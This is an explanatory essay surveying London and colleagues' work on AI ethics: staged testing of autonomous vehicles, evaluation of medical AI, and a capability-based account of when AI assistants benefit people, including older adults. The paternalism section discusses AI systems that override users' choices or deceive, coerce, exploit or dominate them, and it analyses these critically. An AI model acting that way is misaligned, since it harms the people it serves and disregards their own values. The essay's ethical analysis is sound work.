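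The US Department of Transportation had suggested writing new performance standards. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, explain why they doubt this would be enough. A performance standard sets a tolerance for a function, such as braking, in a known context. Where the context varies, a human usually checks it, as when a driver decides whether the road is suitable for cruise control. An autonomous car takes over that judgement as well. It has to recognize its situation and choose how to behave, and nobody can list all the situations in advance, so regulators don't know what to set a tolerance for.

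London and Danks propose that regulators approve an "ensemble", which includes a self-driving car's hardware and software, together with the models and constraints that define where the car should operate and what it should do there. Suppose a self-driving delivery truck drives only between an airport and a few depots. If its owner wants to send it to any address in the city, the truck becomes part of a different ensemble and needs new tests, even though its code is the same.

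### Three stages of testing

Early-phase testing takes place in simulations and controlled physical environments. Developers systematically vary the conditions to find where the vehicle fails. They use the results to refine the ensemble and to build a model that predicts which changes in the vehicle's surroundings will degrade its performance. They must give regulators this information before the vehicle goes onto real roads.

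In transitional testing, developers test the vehicle on real roads under close monitoring, starting in ideal conditions and adding difficulty. They have to choose the conditions deliberately. London and Danks consider a claim like "accident-free for two million miles" relatively uninformative, because a regulator can't learn from it where the car drove or what conditions it faced. This stage ends when the developers believe, and the regulator agrees, that the vehicle can operate independently in its designated area.

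Confirmatory testing then measures how reliable the vehicle is over a longer period in uncontrolled conditions. At first, trained engineers supervise it and log every time they intervene. If they change the ensemble to fix a fault, they may have to repeat earlier tests. London and Danks compare this stage to the years of monitoring that follow a drug's approval, when doctors prescribe it to a wider range of patients.

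The regulator would resemble the FDA. It could keep a vehicle off the market, demand all data from its design and testing, and require changes after approval. It would also set the safety benchmarks through a transparent process that involves the public, which partly addresses the worry about who chooses them.

London and Danks accept that their system would slow some development, but they think the delay is worthwhile because buyers can't judge the risks themselves and failures can kill. They take the objection that other road users never consented to the experiment more seriously. They reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, so it is better to have an authority that can stop a test when it goes wrong. This is a good argument for supervised over unsupervised testing, but a weaker answer to a pedestrian who would prefer no testing on her street at all.

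They also mention the risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, but offer no remedy. I think this is a bigger problem for the proposal than they acknowledge. The regulator would keep companies' proprietary data confidential, so the public would have to trust its judgement and might not find out if the industry had captured it.

### The model as part of a treatment

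McCradden and colleagues apply the same idea to medical AI. They argue that a model's benefit to patients depends on the knowledge and practices around it, just as a drug helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and for the right condition. They illustrate their six-part framework with IDx-DR, a system that the FDA approved for detecting more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

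| Part of the framework | IDx-DR |
|---|---|
| Use case | Earlier referral from primary care, to reduce vision loss; nobody had directly measured this benefit |
| Task and outcome | Recommends either a referral or another screening in 12 months |
| Performance threshold | Sensitivity above 75% and specificity above 77.5%; it achieved 87% and 90% |
| Performance across groups | No significant differences by race, ethnicity or sex; slightly higher specificity in people over 65 |
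| Conditions of use | Standard camera, operators with four hours of training, patients with no earlier retinopathy diagnosis |
| Monitoring | The algorithm is "locked"; the researchers found no published account of continuing safety checks |

The intended use has to specify the population because the share of positive results that are correct depends on how common the disease is. At the 24% prevalence that McCradden and colleagues report, 73% of the system's positive results are correct. Suppose a clinic uses the system where only 8% of patients have the disease, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Out of 1,000 patients, it would correctly flag about 70 of the 80 who are ill, but also flag 92 of the 920 who aren't. Only about 43% of its positive results would be correct, and the clinic would send more people to a specialist for each case it found.

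In 2019, London cited the IDx-DR trial when he called for prospective trials with clinically meaningful outcomes. The 2023 paper discusses the trial more cautiously. The trial tested the system's accuracy at ten primary care sites, but not whether patients saw specialists sooner or kept more of their sight.

Under this framework, developers and researchers have to describe all six parts and produce evidence that the whole arrangement does more good than the alternatives. Hospitals have to keep to the tested conditions and monitor the results, which can take a lot of work. The sepsis warning system SepsisWatch relied heavily on nurses who pressed care teams to respond to its alerts, so a hospital that bought the software without providing the nurses could not expect the same benefit. McCradden and colleagues consider interpretability desirable but neither necessary nor sufficient for deployment.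 They had not yet tested whether their framework improves decisions in practice.

### Hospitals, funders and executives

Developers often have little incentive to do all this. In his 2022 paper, London complains that medical AI rewards people for producing new models and publications, so many teams build models for the same task and few compare them. He gives different groups different jobs:

- Funders, health systems, clinicians and developers should look for tasks where AI would add significant value, instead of starting from whatever data are available. They should also invest in collecting data for those tasks.
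- Universities, professional societies, funders and health systems should reward long collaborations between fields. Clinicians need training in what AI can't do, and computer scientists could spend time on clinical rotations.
- Researchers, journal editors and regulators should agree on a way to label how mature a system is, from proof of concept to monitoring in use. The label should give the intended use and list likely uses that nobody has validated.

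London goes further in *A Justice-Led Approach to AI Innovation* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2024), arguing that ethical frameworks rarely specify the duties of the politicians, philanthropic officers, corporate executives and heads of government agencies who decide much of what research happens. Research ethics in the United States rests largely on the Belmont Report of 1979, which covers how investigators treat the people they study. Each trial in a set of cancer trials might be valuable and fair to its participants while the set as a whole favours the health needs of advantaged groups, which an ethics board reviewing one trial at a time won't see.

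London holds that justice requires people to be equally free to form and pursue their own plans of life. He wants governments and other basic institutions to use funding, regulation and incentives to steer innovation towards that end. They might reward companies for medical tools that serve people whom the market neglects. They should also intervene when AI leads courts, employers or lenders to treat people unequally. He doesn't expect innovators to repair every harm themselves. If a new technology puts people out of work, government and civil society are responsible for helping them find new jobs.

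In February 2024 London also posted *Accountability for Responsible AI Practices: Ethical Responsibilities of Senior Leadership*. Senior leaders matter to his account of testing because engineers can't run a trial that nobody has funded, and they may be unable to delay a launch that a chief executive has promised to investors. So senior leaders must provide the money, time and authority for validation, and answer for the result if they don't.

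Assigning duties to so many people risks letting each blame the others. Defining a system's use helps when the system fails, because it separates what the developer promised from what the hospital did. It helps less when the harm is that nobody built a tool for some group of patients, since no single person has broken a rule. London relies on incentives in such cases. He describes his 2024 essay as a sketch, and it leaves open which institution should act first.

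### Models with no single use

London's tests depend on an intended use, which general-purpose models don't have. A hospital might use the same language model to summarize records, draft letters and suggest diagnoses. McCradden and colleagues left generative models to future work.

Their framework still suggests a partial answer, which is to treat the language model like the delivery truck. A hospital could validate it for writing discharge summaries with a particular set of instructions and a doctor checking each summary. It would then need new evidence before using the model to decide which patients to see first. This is workable, but if the supplier updates the model, every one of these uses may need testing again. A doctor who opens the summarizing tool can also ask it about a drug dose. The hospital could block such questions, but that would remove much of what makes the model useful.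 The hospital has no control over patients who consult a chatbot at home.

The staged approach for cars may fit these models better than a drug's list of approved conditions, because London and Danks designed it for situations that nobody can list in advance. A hospital could start with a narrow set of tasks and widen it as evidence comes in. But the models' failures can be harder to notice than a car crash, because a wrong answer about a patient's symptoms can look much like a right one.

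London also co-wrote *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* with Angus, Khera, Lieu and many others. The report, published in October 2025, came out of a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA*. The group found that the health effects of many AI tools go unmeasured, partly because many tools fall outside the FDA's oversight. They also noted that a tool's effects depend heavily on its interface, its users' training and the setting, which supports evaluating the model together with these factors rather than alone.

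General-purpose models may also have dangerous abilities that nobody intended. In *"Emergent Abilities," AI, and Biosecurity* (2024), London addresses the claim that such abilities appear unexpectedly as models grow, and treats the ambiguity of "emergent" as a problem for policy on biological weapons. He served on the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity from 2020 to 2025, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which published the essay, has since reported on studies of how much AI helps people with real biological work. According to NTI, early results show no significant help yet for novices doing hands-on laboratory tasks, but substantial help with computational biology. NTI considers these studies far more informative about risk than standard benchmarks, and it supports a US bill that would require companies selling synthetic DNA to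 screen orders and verify their customers' identities. In the *Issues in Science and Technology* essay, London also warns that AI threatens citizens' ability to tell truth from fabrication and to hold leaders accountable.

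## When does an AI system benefit the person it affects?

A system can perform its stated task reliably and still do little for the person who uses it. In an interview with Carnegie Mellon University, London asked, "How many people bought an Alexa and don't use it anymore?" He thinks developers often lack a good account of what benefits people, so they aim at a stand-in for it. A system can then meet its target while giving users something trivial, or even harming them.

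London and Hoda Heidari, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, try to supply the missing account in *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), later published in the journal *Minds and Machines* (2024). The paper deals with value specification, which means deciding which goals and limits an AI system should follow, and whose. London and Heidari answer that the goals should be those of the person the system affects, within limits that protect everyone's basic entitlements. That person need not be a user, and may be, for example, a job applicant who never learns that software rejected her.

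### Ways of living and life plans

London and Heidari start from the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge a person's situation by what she is able to do and be. A book is of little use to someone who can't read it. What a person can do depends on her resources *x*, her characteristics *c* (such as eyesight or literacy) and the conditions of her society *s* (such as whether a bus runs to the library). A pattern of use *f* turns these into a way of living *b*, so that *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*).

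The set Q contains every way of living open to her:

Q = {b : b = f(x; s, c) for some x and f available to her}

Some of these may leave her hungry or friendless. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities to which everyone has a right, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with other people and play. London and Heidari use a function *r* to rate each way of living on such capabilities, and a threshold θ to mark the minimum for each. Q* contains the ways of living that meet every minimum:

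Q* = {b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ}

How well a person's life goes by her own standards is a separate question. The function *v* represents her considered values and scores each way of living on each of her life goals. London and Heidari distinguish it from *u*, which represents any other preference she might act on, such as a sudden craving. Choosing by *u* is harmless when she is picking a pencil, but they call it a breakdown in agency when the choice is momentous and *u* conflicts with *v*. Agency here means the ability to form, pursue and revise a plan of life and to make choices that express it.

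One plan is better than another if it scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. M contains the plans that no available alternative beats in this way:

M = {b in Q : no b′ in Q has v(b′) > v(b)}

London and Heidari keep the scores separate because combining them on a single scale requires assuming that a person can trade any part of her life for any other. Many people would reject that assumption about, say, their children.

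M usually lies inside Q*, since most people's plans depend on health, company and some control over their surroundings. But someone may value climbing steep mountains without safety gear. London and Heidari think society owes her the real freedom to live above the minimum, but that it may go only so far in forcing her to use that freedom, because it must also respect her.

### Two conditions and an example

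They define an interaction as anything another person or an AI system does that changes *x*, *c* or *s*. They say a permissible interaction must meet two conditions. First, if Q* had something in it beforehand, it must not be empty afterwards. Second, for every plan in M, the person must still have that plan or another that scores at least as high on every goal.

In an invented case, a woman has two life goals, her career and her family, and can choose from three plans. Plan *a* is a full-time job and scores (3,2). Plan *b* is a part-time job and scores (2,3). Plan *c* scores (1,1) and is the only one that falls below a basic entitlement, because it would leave her too poor to look after her health. Q* and M both contain *a* and *b*.

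Now an AI assistant takes over her paperwork and makes a new plan *d* possible, which scores (4,2) and also meets the entitlements. If she loses nothing, the assistant benefits her, because *d* improves on *a* and she can still choose *b*. But suppose her employer introduces the assistant and also abolishes part-time jobs. She then gains *d* but loses *b*, and no remaining plan gives her 3 for family life.

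| Plans open to her | M | Highest total score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a, b | 5 | Starting point |
| a, b, c, d | b, d | 6 | Assistive |
| b, c, d | b, d | 6 | Assistive, since d more than replaces a |
| a, c, d | d | 6 | Breaks the second condition |

A developer who added up the scores would see the same improvement, from 5 to 6, in each of the last three rows. The second condition separates the harmful change from the others, but only because the person affected has no fixed rate at which she would trade career for family. London and Heidari allow *v* to be a single number for people who have such a rate, and if hers were one for one, losing *b* to gain *d* would leave her better off. So a developer needs to know both what the person's goals are and how they relate to each other.

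The first condition is weak because an interaction could destroy all but one of the acceptable ways of living and still satisfy it. London and Heidari rely mostly on the second condition, which protects the particular plans a person has reason to want.

### Trivial and meaningful benefit

An interaction is weakly beneficial if it improves Q as judged by the person's passing preferences. This is easy to achieve. A voice-controlled speaker lets someone play music without finding her phone, which she may enjoy, but for most people it does not change Q* or M.

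London and Heidari reserve the word "assistance" for meaningful benefits, which improve either Q*, as measured by basic capabilities, or M, as measured by considered values. An AI system that plans supply routes after an earthquake can help people get back above the minimum for health or survival. A language model that builds web pages from plain instructions can advance the plans of someone who cares about her small business and can't afford a programmer.

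The distinction makes it harder to advertise a convenience as empowerment. It also draws attention to alternatives to AI, because a developer who wants to help someone reach the library could give her more resources, improve her abilities or support a better bus service. London and Heidari treat the choice among these as an ethical question in every case. Once someone relies on a system for something important, its faults can seriously harm her, so a product that began as a convenience can become high-stakes.

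### When interference is justified

London and Heidari borrow a case from the philosopher Alan Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one of them, distracted, steps onto a downtown train although she wants to go uptown. The other pulls her off. This is paternalism, since it overrides her choice for her own good, but it seems right. They hold that such interference is justified when it passes four tests:

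1. The person who interferes knows what she would choose if she were well informed and acting on her considered values.
2. She is ignorant of some fact that would lead her to that choice.
3. There is no way in the circumstances to tell her and let her choose for herself.
4. The burden on her does not outweigh the risk of letting her go ahead.

Stopping the whole subway train would fail the fourth test. London and Heidari think paternalism is rarely justified, and they warn against designing AI systems to act paternalistically in general, because mistakes about other people's values are likely to be common.

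London and Heidari's AI examples include software that a man installs before a night out to stop him sending messages while drunk, and a filter an older woman sets up to block scam calls. These fit the four tests imperfectly. The drunk man may know every relevant fact and not care at that moment, in which case the second test fails. The software is acceptable because he asked for it while sober and its restrictions are brief. London and Heidari call the fact that he initiated it central, but none of the tests requires advance consent. It should probably be a separate test, partly because it is the easiest justification for a developer to verify.

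### Five ways of going wrong

Interference that fails any of the four tests is unjustified paternalism. Suppose a man worries that his mother will fall and installs a device in her home that reports her movements to him. She has thought about it and values her privacy more than the extra safety. He is acting on his idea of what is good for her instead of her own.

If she accepts the device only because he threatens to stop helping her, and he has no right to stop, he is coercing her. If he hides how much it records, he is deceiving her. London and Heidari use this case for all three wrongs, and it extends to the other two, exploitation and domination. A manufacturer that sold the recordings for profit, without regard to her plans, would be exploiting her. Domination, the broadest category, occurs when one party has enough power over another's information or circumstances to get her to choose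 whatever that party wants, regardless of her values. The purpose can be something other than money, as when someone who controls a social media platform uses it to steer people's politics.

Coercion and deception are methods of interference, while paternalism and exploitation differ in whose good the interference is supposed to serve. One device can therefore involve several wrongs at once, and calling it "biased" or "unfair" would miss most of what is wrong with it.

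The formal conditions don't capture all of this. A person may accept an exploitative offer freely and with full information, and the offer may even add to her options. London and Heidari say that such an offer still violates the first condition, because an unfair deal fails to treat her as an equal and so denies her the capability for affiliation. But the first condition, as they define it, requires only that some acceptable way of living remain, and a person who can turn the offer down still has one. The conditions also fail to capture unused power. A company that could redesign an assistant tomorrow to serve advertisers has not yet changed anyone's options, although on the usual understanding of non-domination it already dominates its users.

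### Alignment with a person's plans

AI researchers use "value alignment" for the problem of getting AI systems to act according to human values. London and Heidari instead call a system aligned if it satisfies the two conditions and assists the people it affects, and they hold that people should rely only on systems that can do this. On their definition, misalignment includes inducing someone to depend on a system that can't respect her as an agent, even if the system does what its maker intended.

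They claim that this connects present harms with those of more powerful future systems. A system that protects people's basic interests and considered plans will be less likely to invade their privacy today or cause a catastrophe later. This is convincing as a goal, since a catastrophe would empty Q* for a great many people, but it is less helpful as a safeguard. The conditions describe how a safe system would affect people, but not how to train one or how to find out whether a very capable system will keep meeting them.

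### Thresholds, changing values and rival claims

Somebody has to set the threshold θ, but London and Heidari don't name a body to do it. They keep θ the same across societies and let it vary only with a person's characteristics, because some people with profound disabilities could never reach certain minimums. That concession is reasonable but risky, since lowering the threshold for a disabled person also makes it easier to say that she has been treated acceptably.

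Considered values are hard to observe. People constantly reveal *u* in what they click and buy, but *v* may become explicit only when they face a difficult decision. Courts and doctors already face this problem when a patient can't decide for herself. Under the usual standard, a relative tries to choose as the patient would have chosen, but critics object that relatives often don't know what she would have chosen. An assistant with years of records might guess better, but only by collecting a lot of private information. Heidari recommends that developers study the life plans of the people they hope to serve before they design anything. She and London also planned workshops to try the framework on current projects and measure whether it helps.

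The model holds *v* fixed. Suppose the woman in the example loses her part-time option and, after a few years with the assistant, stops caring much about family life. According to her new values she has lost nothing, even though she was wronged according to her old ones. People do change their minds for good reasons, so we can't always judge by the old values. But if we always judge by the new ones, a company can make its product look beneficial by changing what its users want. London and Heidari leave this problem to later work.

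Conflicts between people are the most serious difficulty. If an assistant books its user the last appointment at an eye clinic, and that appointment was essential to one of another patient's best plans, the booking breaks the second condition, although nobody would call it wrong. London and Heidari acknowledge that their model doesn't rank competing claims, which they regard as a question of justice. But the second condition as they state it has no exception for fair competition, and almost any useful system will take something from somebody. The condition works better as a warning that a loss needs justifying than as a strict test of what is permissible.

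### From a vocabulary to a training method

In 2023, London and Heidari offered the model's mathematics as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers. They wrote that they did not intend anyone to put the model into code and automate compliance with it, and that they expected serious ethical and technical problems if someone tried.

London also co-wrote an October 2025 paper on multi-objective reinforcement learning for beneficent AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, normally a single number. The multi-objective version gives it a separate reward for each objective. Developers then look for the Pareto set, as a separate work, *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025), explains. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) belongs to this set if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least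 one. The October paper's lead author uses simulations to study how AI systems trade off objectives, according to an Oregon State University profile.

The method suits the 2023 model because neither adds a person's goals into one total. But a policy that steers the woman into plan *d* and closes off *b* can belong to the Pareto set, since *d* is one of the best outcomes available. That policy would still break London and Heidari's second condition, which protects the choice between *b* and *d*. To respect that condition, a developer would have to reward the system for the options it leaves open as well as for the outcome it produces.

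Researchers can study such trade-offs in simulation and still heed the caution expressed in 2023. They would go against it by treating a high reward as proof that a system respects someone's life plan, because a developer must still decide which goals to count and how to measure them.

### Assistants for older people

Ageing is the main practical case for this work. AARP's *AI and Independence* (2026) reports a survey in which 53% of adults were extremely or very concerned about keeping their independence as they grow older. One participant said that a person might have a support system, "but you are the driver".

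Voice assistants can already set reminders, but someone has to foresee the need for one and decide when it should sound. Memory loss and declining judgement make this difficult. In *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults* (2023), London, Razin and colleagues consider assistants that would do this planning themselves. They argue that such planning requires moral discernment, the ability to notice morally relevant features of a situation and how much they matter.

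They imagine Ann, a woman in her seventies whose doctor has urged her over several visits to see a dietitian. The doctor now warns her about diabetes and brings up sweets again. "What do I have to lose?" Ann replies. The doctor understands that she has agreed to see the dietitian. An assistant that recorded only the literal words would miss the commitment, and Ann might forget it.

Later Ann arranges breakfast with her daughter before a ten o'clock appointment with an eye specialist, and then learns that she must fast for twelve hours beforehand. Her calendar shows no overlap, but a human carer would see the conflict and move the breakfast to lunchtime. The carer would also know to ring the doctor's office if Ann's blood results didn't arrive, because her sight may depend on them.

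These are thought experiments, and part of the technical worry is out of date. Given the doctor's instructions and Ann's calendar, a current language model would probably infer that fasting rules out breakfast. It would still need a record of the earlier visits to determine what Ann had agreed to. The assistant could ask her to confirm each entry, but if it asks too often, she ends up doing the work it was supposed to take over, and she may not remember the answer. London and colleagues also argue that a system with such intimate access to a person's life should have to act in that person's interests, as a trustee does, which would rule out some ways of making money from it.

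### When the assistant is no longer enough

London and Heidari assume that the person affected is a competent adult. In February 2026, London and colleagues including Chang, Reig and Forlizzi considered what happens as competence declines. They define an agency transfer point as the point at which a person can no longer perform an important task, so someone else has to take responsibility for it. An AI system might avert such a point by, for example, helping a person manage her money. If her decline continues, she will face the transfer point again, and they say that few people have recognized this. They add that safe and effective systems of this kind do not yet exist.

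*When minimal assistance is not enough* describes similar "transition points" in a study of older adults doing everyday tasks. At these points, brief spoken prompts no longer kept people safe or let them continue. The paper recommends giving much fuller help only at these points, so that people keep as much control as possible. An agency transfer point goes further because another person takes over the responsibility.

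London and his co-authors consider requiring contingency planning as a condition of using the assistant. Ann might have to say, while she still can, who should take over her finances and what signs should prompt the change. Like the drunk man with his software, she would be consenting in advance to limits on her later choices. But her limits might last for the rest of her life rather than one night, and her values could change in that time. A strict requirement would also deny help to people who can't bear to plan for their own decline or have nobody to name. It would be fairer to offer help with the planning, a role London and his co-authors consider for conversational AI, and to let people revise their plans for as long as they are able.

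The plan would also have to cover what the assistant may tell Ann's family. *Can You Keep a Secret?*, an interview study of ten pairs of older adults in cognitive decline and their informal carers, found that the older adults kept control partly by giving particular tasks to particular people and by not telling their adult children about all the care they received. Many had also given up some daily activities to spare their carers. An assistant that reported everything to the family might make care easier to organize, but it might also take away one of the few ways these people still had to keep control. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) ask whom an AI agent should work for when it holds information that an older person doesn't want shared. Ann's contingency plan would need to include an answer before her daughter starts asking the assistant how Ann is.
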